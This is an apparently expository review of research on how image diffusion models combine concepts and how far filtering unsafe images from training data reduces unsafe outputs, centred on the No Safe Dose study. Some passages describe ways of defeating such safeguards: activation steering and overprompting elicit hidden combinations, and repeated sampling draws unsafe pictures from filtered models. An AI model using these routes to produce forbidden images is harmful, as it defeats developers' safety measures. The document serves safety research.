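The researchers tried fine-tuning the model to stop it from drawing small triangles in place of small circles. Adding large blue triangles to the data didn't help, and adding small circles made the model forget other things it had learned. They conclude that fine-tuning is "generally insufficient" for teaching a model a new capability.

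That conclusion applies to a tiny model with very narrow training. A large pretrained model has seen small and large versions of thousands of things, and users regularly teach such models new subjects with a few images. The experiment is better evidence that two concepts can be hard to separate after a model has learned them as one.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach

Even when a model has learned to combine two concepts, an ordinary prompt may not produce the combination. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. They prompted the models for small blue circles at many points during training.

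At first, the models drew something close to one of the combinations in their training data. Which one depended on concept signal, the researchers' term for how much the image changes when a property changes. Models learned colour sooner when red and blue differed strongly, and size sooner when the two sizes did. Later in training, the images began to move away from the familiar combinations but were still wrong. The researchers suspected that the models could already vary size and colour independently, but that the request was failing to trigger this ability.

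They tested this with two other ways of requesting a small blue circle:

- They changed the model's internal activations during generation, adding or subtracting the components that correspond to a concept such as blue.
- They exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by replacing the red, green and blue values (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) with (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). They call this overprompting.

In five training runs, both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps onward. Ordinary requests succeeded only from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others. None of the methods worked before about 6,000 steps.

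In a further test, the researchers put the part of the finished model that processes the request into earlier versions of the model. When the finished model could follow ordinary requests, the earlier versions could then draw small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other methods. So these versions could already draw the combination but hadn't yet learned to connect the request with it.

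A model may be able to draw a combination of concepts and still fail when someone asks for it. Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. For example, a student who knows the answer but misreads the question has competence without performance.

Park and colleagues found a larger gap with CelebA. They trained the model for 2 million steps without photographs of women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts never produced the combination reliably, but changing its internal activations did.

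A developer who tries many prompts and never gets a forbidden image has measured only how the model responds to prompts. Changing the model's activations can't create an ability it lacks, so if repeated attempts to produce the image that way also fail, they are better evidence that the ability is missing than failed prompts are.

Park and colleagues propose that large generative models also have hidden capabilities, but their experiments don't show how common these are. Kang and colleagues, and Samuel and colleagues, got rare combinations and objects out of larger models without retraining them, which also suggests that such capabilities exist.

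### Captions that leave out a property

Incomplete captions can also stop a model from separating two concepts. People rarely write "red strawberry", because most strawberries are red. Park and colleagues asked a recent image model for a yellow strawberry, and it drew a red one.

They reproduced the effect by hiding the word "red" in some descriptions of red triangles and then asking for a blue triangle, which the model had never seen. When they never hid the word, the model drew the blue triangle correctly. As they hid the word more often, the triangle turned purple, and when they hid it every time, the triangle turned red because the model had learned redness as part of what "triangle" means.

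Even so, the model sometimes still had the ability. With half of the words hidden, overprompting produced blue triangles every time after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with coloured shapes but left each property out of the description 10% of the time. Composition typically failed, even when the final request named every property. Replacing exact values with broad labels, such as "red" for a precise hue, also made composition less stable. They observed the same behaviour with text prompts.

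In the same study, diffusion models combined concepts well, while MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing from a fixed set of image pieces, struggled. Changing MaskGIT to predict continuous values improved its results substantially. The results for diffusion models may therefore not apply to every image generator.

Detailed captions should make it easier for a model to combine concepts. They help it draw a yellow strawberry, but they could also help it draw a forbidden combination whose images the developer has removed.

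### How far beyond the data a model can go

Image models can combine familiar values more easily than they can produce values outside the range they were trained on. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, using simple shapes in 64-by-64-pixel images. They trained models on a limited range of sizes, positions, angles or counts, then requested values between the trained ones and outside the range.

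| Property | Training range | Values tested outside it | Accuracy between trained values | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Size (radius) | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | about 5 to 6 pixels further out | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining angles | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 objects | not applicable | 52.5% |

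The averages depend heavily on which values the researchers tested. For size, every run succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above, so a narrower test would have given a higher score. Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. For rotation, four of ten runs were accurate at nearly every angle, while three failed near the angle furthest from the training range. For count, one of three runs failed on everything except an empty picture.

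The researchers increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images without widening the range of values, but accuracy outside that range didn't improve by more than the normal variation between runs.

They then tested new combinations of values that were all within the training range. The variety of combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. Four shapes and eight colours give 32 combinations, and the researchers trained on 8, 16 or 24 of them while keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose with variety, even though each training combination had fewer images. With 24 combinations and 10,000 images, the model drew all the others correctly. Increasing the number of images per combination brought no consistent benefit.

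In a related experiment with about 15,000 images, accuracy on new combinations was around 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared in at least six. Accuracy also rose with variety for most other pairs of properties. Shape and count was an exception, mainly because the models often drew objects that touched and merged.

Composition is harder when a picture contains several objects. For *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), Jeong, Uselis and colleagues built a dataset of coloured spheres and cubes from which they could leave out chosen pairs, such as a particular colour with a particular number of objects. The more pairs they left out, the worse the models did on the missing ones. Giving each object the right colour was easiest, producing the right number of objects was harder, and placing them correctly relative to each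 other was hardest. They point out that earlier successes mostly involved single objects and continuous inputs, such as exact colour values, which make the task easier.

Sethi and colleagues also found that a model can be worse at producing values it wasn't trained on when it is prompted with words instead of numbers. In most of their experiments the model received numbers. When they replaced these with sentences encoded by CLIP, accuracy on sizes between the trained ones fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, and accuracy outside the trained range fell to zero. They ran this test only once per property, but it suggests that results from models with numerical inputs may overstate what an ordinary text prompt can do.

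### When parts combine, and when they don't

Variety in the data makes composition more likely, but models trained on the same images can still differ in how well they compose. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on the same scenes of one to three objects but gave them the objects' locations in different forms, then requested scenes with more objects. A model given a grid marking every object could place up to seven. A model given the same locations as a list could place only three, and one given the location of just one object per image could place only two.

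Bradley's explanation is that composition works when each part of the image depends only on the part of the request that concerns it. Suppose c₁ says that a sphere belongs in region A, and c₂ says that a cube belongs in region B. If the regions don't affect each other, the probability of an image x is

p(x | c₁, c₂) = p(x_A | c₁) · p(x_B | c₂) · p(x_rest)

To denoise the image, the model has to estimate how the logarithm of this probability changes when a pixel changes. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a pixel in region A appears only in the first term. The model can therefore denoise that pixel using c₁ and the rest of region A, whatever c₂ is. If it has learned to draw a sphere in region A and a cube in region B, it can draw both without having seen an example of the two together. Bradley proves that a distribution has this structure if and only if its ideal denoiser has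 these limited dependencies.

The experiments agreed with the theory. The model that could place seven objects relied mainly on nearby locations in the request, and the others didn't. To test whether this caused the difference, Bradley changed the architecture of the model that could place only two objects so that each region could use only nearby information. It could then place nine objects with the same data and the same kind of request.

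Many combinations of concepts don't divide neatly into regions of the image. A watercolour style affects the whole picture, and a cat holding chopsticks has to touch them. Bradley suggests that a model can instead separate the concepts in its internal features. In SDXL, features for different animals resembled each other more than they resembled features for art styles or foods. This may help explain why the model can draw familiar animals in unfamiliar styles.

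*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the division breaks down or training data are thin. The researchers trained a model on pictures of rooms and tried to combine two objects by adding the model's separate estimates for each:

log p(sofa and painting) = log p(sofa) + log p(painting) − log p(base) + constant

Here p(base) describes a reference set of room pictures. The subtraction is necessary because both estimates already include the room.

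A sofa and a framed painting usually occupy different parts of a room, while a sofa and a coffee table need the same floor space. When the training data contained plenty of rooms with both objects, the model mostly combined the sofa and painting correctly but often failed with the sofa and table. When such rooms were rare, it produced the sofa and painting together only occasionally and the sofa and table never, and many of the pictures were distorted.

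The researchers argue that where training data is sparse, the main problem is the model's estimates. A denoiser learns from the images it sees, so its estimates are least reliable for the unusual images that a new combination requires. They tested this in a two-dimensional example where they could calculate the correct answer. When the combination was rare in the training data rather than common, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.11 with exact estimates and from 0.07 to 0.39 with learned ones. A correction method that should have improved the result raised the error with learned estimates to 2.82 and left the error with exact estimates almost unchanged.

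Soiffer and colleagues show why a model that draws two things well separately may not be able to put them together. They studied models with standard training and combined concepts only during generation. They don't show that one large model will fail when a prompt names both objects, and they suggest that models working on compressed images, such as Stable Diffusion, might do better.

### From coloured shapes to large models

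Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and flies that biologists study. Such models can suggest how composition works, but their thresholds and training times don't transfer directly to a large image generator. Researchers have to study models trained on real photographs to find out what does transfer.

Bradley gives one direct example. An image generator trained on a known set of Flickr photographs could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, although no training image showed that combination. This shows that composition can happen outside toy datasets, but not how often it does.

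The best large-scale measurement concerns CLIP rather than an image generator. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tested CLIP on photographs containing combinations of objects that the researchers could not find together in its training data. Given a caption, CLIP found the matching photograph about as well for these combinations as for familiar ones. How often each individual object appeared in the training data predicted the results well.

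The researchers averaged the objects' frequencies with the geometric mean, which for two objects is √(f₁ · f₂). If one appears in 100 training images and the other in a million, the mean is 10,000. Adding 9,900 images of the rare object raises the mean to 100,000. Getting the same increase from the common object would take 99 million more images. The rarest part of a combination therefore usually limits it most. The method for counting concepts can miss images, so some of the combinations may not have been entirely new to CLIP.

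Image generators have further difficulties because they must depict both the parts and how they relate. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut. The more often a relation appeared in the training data, the worse the model was at reversing it. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes a similar effect for unusual features, where a model that can draw both dolphins and thorns may still draw an ordinary dolphin when prompted for a thorny one.

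Newer models are better at some of this. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained open-weight models on simple requests for red circles and arrows. FLUX.2 klein, from 2026, put the circle in the requested part of the picture 89.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It drew the right number of circles 58.0% of the time, the best result of the eight. None of the models followed a requested size better than chance. Large models therefore have limits similar to those in toy experiments, but these limits differ greatly between skills and shrink as models improve.

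### Removing a combination or removing an ingredient

Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from drawing cats on skateboards by deleting every picture of a cat on a skateboard from the training data. The remaining pictures still show cats on sofas, chairs and windowsills, and skateboards under people and dogs. Models are best at producing a missing combination when each part appears in many others. The filter may make the result less reliable, particularly because the cat and the skateboard have to touch, but the developer shouldn't count on the model being unable to draw it.

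Deleting all skateboards is much more effective, because the model would have no wheels-under-a-board pattern to attach to the word, and prompts can't supply one. Experiments by Sethi and colleagues suggest that this is hard to overcome. Their models had seen circles of many sizes and still failed when the requested size was a little too far outside the range. A model that had never seen an ingredient at all would have even less relevant training data.

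An ingredient of a concept can have parts of its own. A skateboard is a board with wheels, so a user might get something close to one by describing those parts. But if an ingredient appears almost only in the forbidden images, deleting those images also removes the ingredient. Before filtering, a developer would need to know which parts of a forbidden concept appear elsewhere in the data, and whether a user could describe them in other words.

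*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from one picture of an unseen combination, such as a digit in a new colour, and searches a trained model for patterns that resemble it. It then combines those patterns to generate more pictures of the new combination, without needing a predefined list of concepts. Even with this access to the model's internal workings, the method has to build its pictures from patterns the model has already learned, so it is better suited to recombining known concepts than to adding a missing one.

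Removing a whole ingredient also makes the model less useful, because it loses every harmless use of that ingredient. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes an extreme case in which researchers removed all people from the training data. They then could not prompt the model to draw people, but it was far less general than existing models. Most developers will want to filter more narrowly, which will leave more of the forbidden concept's ingredients in the data.

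## A controlled test of removing unsafe images from training

To measure how much data filtering changes a model's output, researchers have to train the same model with and without the unsafe images. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of filtering, because their developers varied many other things and often kept their data private. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one model design on image sets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, then gave every model the same 10,000 prompts.

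### Seven training sets

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images, nearly all from the image generators FLUX and Midjourney. They looked for unsafe ones with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that compares a picture with a written policy and returns a verdict, a category and a reason. It flagged 96,000 images, or 1.2%.

In this study, an "unsafe" picture is one that breaks LlavaGuard's default policy, which is set out in full in *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024). The policy has nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. For each, it lists what a picture should not contain and what it can. For example, a picture that promotes drinking alcohol is unsafe, but a picture of a weapon in a legal and safe setting is allowed. Friedrich and colleagues stress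 that this isn't a legal definition, and they did not train or test on illegal material.

LlavaGuard is fairly accurate for a tool of its kind. On a test set with human labels, it caught 91.4% of the unsafe pictures, and 88.0% of the pictures it flagged were unsafe. People also often disagree about whether a picture is unsafe. In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three annotators labeled 12,932 pictures with an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

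The seven training sets and the resulting unsafe rates were as follows.

| Training set | Images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtered | 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| Original | 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| Original plus unsafe duplicates | 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| Original plus more unsafe duplicates | 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
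| Random million | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| Random 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| Million with every unsafe image | 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

The model was PRX, a flow-matching design with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen text encoder called T5-Gemma. Each version trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time. The researchers also trained a version with 3.6 billion parameters on the filtered and original sets, and its unsafe rates were almost the same, at 16.3% and 19.7%. They didn't test other architectures.

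Of the 10,000 prompts, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were meant to produce unsafe pictures, with 1,000 for each category. Many came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts, so they resemble what some users ask for. But because 90% of the prompts were meant to produce unsafe pictures, the rates in the table are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see one.

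### The rate rises quickly, then levels off

At full size, the unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the unsafe share rose from 0% to 9.6%. Most of the increase came early, and going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one point. The researchers summarised the pattern with a saturating curve:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

Here p is the unsafe share and q the unsafe rate, both in per cent. At p = 1.2 the fraction is one half, so by this curve the original data produce half of the total effect. At p = 5 the fraction is 0.84 and the predicted rate is 25.5%. The fit is weak evidence for the curve's exact shape, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the seven sets contain only four different shares.

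A further training set, with an unsafe share of 0.6%, shows the early rise in more detail. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, the rate was 15.6% with no flagged images, 18.4% at 0.6% and 20.0% at 1.2%. The first 48,000 unsafe images apparently raised the rate more than the next 48,000, so a filter that catches only half of them may give well under half of the benefit of removing them all. This experiment doesn't test Okawa and colleagues' hope that an imperfect filter might still leave too few images for a model to learn from, since 48,000 images is far above any threshold they or Verma and colleagues found.

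Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the filtered set and five on the original, then generated images from each model five times. The rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the filtered set (average 17.7%) and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the original (average 21.8%). The exact spread is uncertain because the published figures seem to contain a copying error. In both conditions, the five results for one training seed are identical to the five for one generation seed. A separate replication gave a similar gap, with two runs on filtered data both at 15.6% and two on the original data at 20.0% and 19.7%.

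The study also used three other safety classifiers: LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma 2 and the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. All four gave the lowest unsafe rate for the filtered model, a higher rate for the original data and the highest at a 5% share. The filtered model's rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier, so an unsafe rate is more useful for comparing models under one classifier than as an absolute figure.

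On the harmless prompts, LlavaGuard flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures, with no upward trend as the unsafe share of the training data rose. The researchers attribute these flags to classifier noise. On prompts that sought something unsafe, the rate did rise, from 18.3% for the filtered model to 22.8% for the model trained on the original data and 29.2% for the model trained with the highest share of unsafe images.

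The paper reports that filtering lowered the rate on unsafe prompts by about ten points, from 28.2% to 18.3%. That comparison starts from the 5% set, which the researchers made by duplicating unsafe images. Compared with the original data, filtering lowered the rate by 4.5 points, or about a fifth.

Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The researchers generated 30,000 pictures from captions of everyday scenes and compared them with real photographs using FID, a statistical distance for which lower is better. The FID was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one. Their CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its caption, were 0.261 and 0.260 respectively. These tests would probably miss the loss of a narrow subject such as anatomical illustration, because the filter removed only 1.2% of the images and the captions describe ordinary things.

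### Share, number and exposure

The unsafe share of a training set is p = U / N, where U is the number of unsafe images and N is the total number of images. Adding unsafe images normally raises both U and p, so the researchers designed pairs of training sets that differed in either U or p, but not both.

Cutting the training set from 7.94 million images to one million while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images but didn't significantly change the unsafe rate (20.6% before and 21.5% after). Keeping all 96,000 unsafe images but far fewer safe ones raised the rate from 20.6% to 26.2%. The share of unsafe images therefore mattered more than their number. The exception was a set of 100,000 images, which had the same 1.2% share but a significantly higher unsafe rate than the original set. The researchers suspect that so little variety made the model worse in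 general.

In these comparisons, repeated exposure to the unsafe images may have raised the rate, rather than their larger share of the training set. Every model processed 25.6 million images in training (100,000 steps of 256), which meant about three passes through the original set or about 26 through a million-image set. The same 96,000 unsafe images therefore appeared roughly 310,000 times in the first case and 2.5 million times in the second.

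To check, the researchers kept training the model with a 0.6% share of unsafe images for another 100,000 steps. This doubled the number of unsafe images it had processed, but its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The model trained on the original set had processed about as many unsafe images and had a rate of 20.0%. This suggests that the share of unsafe images matters more than the number, but the result comes from a single run, and the 1.2-point difference between the two models isn't large when each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Friedrich and colleagues limit their claim to models with the same training budget.

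If the unsafe rate depends on the share of unsafe images in the training data rather than their number, a developer can lower it by adding safe images as well as by removing unsafe ones. Thresholds such as the 364 images that Verma and colleagues found for celebrities would also not carry over to datasets of a very different size.

### Nudity responded more than hate or self-harm

LlavaGuard assigns each flagged picture to one category, so the researchers could see which kinds of unsafe output depended on the training data.

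| Category | Share of flagged images in the original data | Unsafe rate at 0% | Unsafe rate at 1.2% | Unsafe rate at 9.6% | Change, 0% to 9.6% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% | +2.36 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% | +2.13 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% | +1.49 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 1.99% | +0.99 |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 1.31% | 2.29% | +0.89 |
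| Weapons and substances | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% | +0.76 |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% | +0.64 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% | +0.37 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.53% | +0.17 |

Across the seven training sets, nudity and sexual content in the models' outputs rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for each. Hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation, and both fell slightly as the unsafe share rose from 0% to 1.2%. Weapons and substances made up 37.5% of the flagged training images, the most of any category, but contributed only 0.8 points of the increase in unsafe outputs over that range, while nudity contributed 1.8.

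Friedrich and colleagues suggest that some categories depend on specific visual knowledge and others on context. A model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like. Whether a scene is humiliating or hateful depends on how familiar things relate to each other, and a model can learn those things from harmless pictures. If so, removing examples from training should work well against nudity and poorly against hate.

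The explanation is reasonable, but others also fit the data. The original set contained only about 200 pictures of self-harm (0.2% of 96,000). To reach the higher shares, the researchers added duplicates in equal numbers from every category, so the 9.6% set had roughly 80,000 copies of those 200 or so pictures. The unsafe rate for self-harm rose by less than half a point, which may only mean that repeating pictures has less effect than adding different ones.

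The way LlavaGuard sorts pictures could also hide an effect. It flagged 609 of 4,000 sampled pictures from the filtered model as unsafe, and 68 of these came from self-harm prompts. But it labels only 0.23% of the model's pictures as self-harm, or about nine in 4,000. Most of the 68 must have gone into other categories, so the self-harm figure understates how often those prompts produced unsafe pictures.

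Classifiers are also worse at recognising these categories. Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers using the F1 score, which combines missed images and false alarms into one number. The average was nearly 0.8 for sexual content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation system caught 4.3% of AI-generated hate images and Amazon's Rekognition 6.8%. LlavaGuard performs more evenly across categories in its developers' tests, but a classifier that misses many hateful images will show little change in their number even if the model produces more or fewer of them.

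### Why the filtered model still produced unsafe pictures

The filtered model was trained without any images that LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe, yet LlavaGuard flagged 16.6% of the model's output. The researchers trained several more models without flagged images to find out why.

| Which images the filter kept | Images | Text encoder | Unsafe rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
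| Safe according to all four classifiers | 6.69 million | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard, smaller set | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers, smaller set | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| Real photographs, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | Safe-CLIP | 9.6% |

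The filter may have missed some unsafe images, since at least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed. The researchers call this far too little to explain the unsafe output, but their own main result shows that a 1.2% share of unsafe images can raise the rate of such output by four points. Missed images might therefore account for a few points. With the strictest filter, which kept only pictures that all four classifiers passed, the rate was three points lower but still 13.6%, and that drop could be chance, given how much the filtered models varied between runs.

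The strict filter is also less informative than it sounds. It discarded 14.7% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed, mostly because of LlamaGuard-3, which flagged 12.8% of the full dataset. LlamaGuard-3 caught only 0.56% of the unsafe pictures in Helff and colleagues' test set, so many of the images it removed here may have been harmless. But errors specific to LlavaGuard can't explain much of the unsafe output that remained, because LlavaGuard also measured that output. If it consistently misses some kind of unsafe picture in the training data, it will miss that kind in the model's output too.

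The text encoder is another candidate. T5-Gemma learned from web text that no one had filtered for this experiment, and Friedrich and colleagues named it as the cause in the first version of their paper. Their evidence was the experiment with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained to ignore unsafe content. They used 165,000 sets of matched safe and unsafe sentences and images. If T₀ is the original encoder, T the retrained one, t* an unsafe sentence and c(t*) the same sentence with its unsafe content removed, the aim was

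T(t*) ≈ T(c(t*)) ≈ T₀(c(t*))

Safe-CLIP should turn an unsafe request into nearly the same vectors as its cleaned version, so the denoiser gets little sign that the user wanted anything unsafe. Like a prompt filter, it can therefore lower the unsafe rate, but the drop isn't evidence of where the model's knowledge lies. The rate was 14.7% with ordinary CLIP, which is the fairest comparison because it has the same architecture, and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP.

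Safe-CLIP worked better than filtering as a safety measure. The unsafe rate was 13.0% with Safe-CLIP and unfiltered data, compared with 16.6% with T5-Gemma and filtered data. But a developer has to choose the encoder before pretraining, since it is hard to replace afterwards.

The latest version of the paper tests the encoder more directly. The researchers averaged the vectors of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed that component from the prompt vectors during generation. If d is the direction, scaled to length one, each vector v becomes v − (v · d)d. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after it, while removing a random direction gave 15.4%, so no single direction of this kind was responsible for the unsafe images. The encoder presumably passes on unsafe requests in a more complicated way, since the denoiser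 responds to them.

Classifier error probably explains part of the remainder. After 25,000 training steps, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the pictures in one run on filtered data and 28.8% in another, almost the same as the rates for the original data at that stage. By 100,000 steps both had fallen to 15.6%. The early rates were probably higher because half-trained models produce distorted bodies and smears of colour that LlavaGuard mistakes for injuries, since a model is unlikely to have learned more about unsafe subjects early in training than later.

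The results for the model trained on only 100,000 images fit this explanation. LlavaGuard classified 8.6% of its pictures as violent, compared with 5.5% for the model trained on the full original set, but it classified fewer as nudity (3.7% against 4.5%). Some of the finished models' pictures that were flagged as violent may also just be damaged. Still, all four classifiers flagged at least 9% of the filtered model's output, and LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of the pictures from harmless prompts, so false alarms on ordinary images can't explain all of the filtered model's flagged pictures.

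The remaining possible explanation is composition, in which PRX combined parts that it saw separately, as the models in the toy experiments did. LlavaGuard's policy leaves many parts in the data that could be combined into unsafe pictures. It permits weapons in safe settings, artistic nudity without visible genitals, and pictures of historical violence. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, it placed about 36,000 pictures in the category of weapons and substances but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. A filter using the same policy would have kept the other 25,000.

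The category figures support the same conclusion. Violence, weapons and substances, animal cruelty and disasters make up 10.3 of the 16.6 points, and a model could assemble many such scenes from people, animals, knives, fire and red liquid. Nudity and sexual content, which depend more on specific examples, make up 5.1 points.

The rate may have risen to 23.1% partly because real photographs supply more of these parts than synthetic pictures do. FLUX and Midjourney may rarely produce some things that appear in web photographs. But a different model captioned the photographs, and the photographs may also have made the output more realistic and so easier to flag. The experiment can't separate these causes.

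Friedrich and colleagues also favour composition as the explanation, having ruled out the alternatives as main causes. They didn't test it directly, for example by removing every picture of a weapon, safe or unsafe, and training again. Their "0%" model was trained without pictures that broke the policy, but its training pictures still showed many of the things the policy covers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model would behave if its training pictures included none of those things.

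A low unsafe rate also gives limited protection against a persistent user. The researchers ran 256 of the prompts through the filtered model 16 times each. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture and 2% always did. The other 40% or so sometimes did, so a user who got a safe picture from one of these could often get an unsafe one by trying again.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures undid much of the benefit

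Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining to make its pictures more attractive. Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, released 3,350 images for this purpose, chosen from about ten billion for their visual quality. Friedrich and colleagues could still download 3,097 of them, and all four classifiers rated the collection entirely safe.

Fine-tuning on these pictures raised the unsafe rate of every model. The filtered model's rate rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is about the rate that the model with a 5% unsafe share had before fine-tuning. The other full-size models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the filtered model and the 9.6% model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

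The model is unlikely to have learned much about unsafe subjects from about 3,000 safe pictures. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so more of them counted as unsafe. When Startsev and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on the same collection, human raters preferred the new pictures for their beauty and detail but mostly saw no significant difference in how well they matched the prompt. If PRX responded similarly, fine-tuning made what it was already drawing clearer, rather than making it follow unsafe prompts more often.

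Too much fine-tuning can also damage pictures in ways that set off the classifier. The original schedule went through the collection about 1,600 times, and repeating it on the Safe-CLIP model produced pictures full of artifacts. The researchers then cut the schedule from 20,000 steps to 1,000. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, the rate of flagged pictures still rose by 8.7 points for the filtered model with T5-Gemma and by 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%, for the one with Safe-CLIP. Training for too long therefore isn't the main cause, and a safety-trained encoder doesn't prevent the rise, although the Safe-CLIP model stayed about six points below the other.

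### Unsafe rates in 17 released models

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Newer models tended to have higher unsafe rates, which rose by about six points a year on average. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was moderate, at 0.58. Rates for hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while the rate for nudity stayed flat.

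The researchers caution that this doesn't necessarily mean developers have become careless. Newer models are more capable and produce more realistic pictures, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that these improvements can raise the unsafe rate without any unsafe training images. Developers also follow different policies. One that concentrates on illegal material may meet its own standard and still do badly under LlavaGuard's, which counts promoting tobacco as unsafe.

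They think nudity may have stayed flat because developers filter it from their training data but do little to filter other categories. That fits the experiment, where filtering had a strong effect on nudity. It doesn't explain why hate and self-harm rose, since changing the training data hardly affected those categories. Better prompt-following is at least as likely a cause, but the comparison can't show this because the 17 models differ in data, size, architecture and encoder.

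Felix Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which sells the FLUX image models and provided some of the computing power for the study. The company has an interest in people believing that rising unsafe rates reflect better models rather than weaker precautions. The study also compares FLUX models with others, and FLUX produced most of the images in the main experiment. The team has made its trained models, generated images and safety labels available so that other researchers can check the results with their own classifiers and policies.

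## What data filtering did in released models

Released models show how filtering works outside experiments, with real users and datasets of hundreds of millions or billions of images. But they almost always differ from one another in more than the filter.

### A strict filter on a closed model

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as an online service and kept the weights private. Before training it on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, the company removed pictures of graphic violence and sexual content. According to OpenAI's post on DALL-E 2's pre-training mitigations, staff defined each category, gathered a few hundred examples of what did and didn't belong in it, and trained image classifiers on them. People then labelled flagged pictures to reduce false alarms, and pictures resembling known misses to find more of what the classifiers overlooked.

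OpenAI set the classifiers to flag anything doubtful. The filtering removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that didn't break the company's rules. OpenAI accepted the loss because training a model on more data later is much easier than removing something it has already learned.

To check the filter, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. This comparison tests the filter directly, but the post gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

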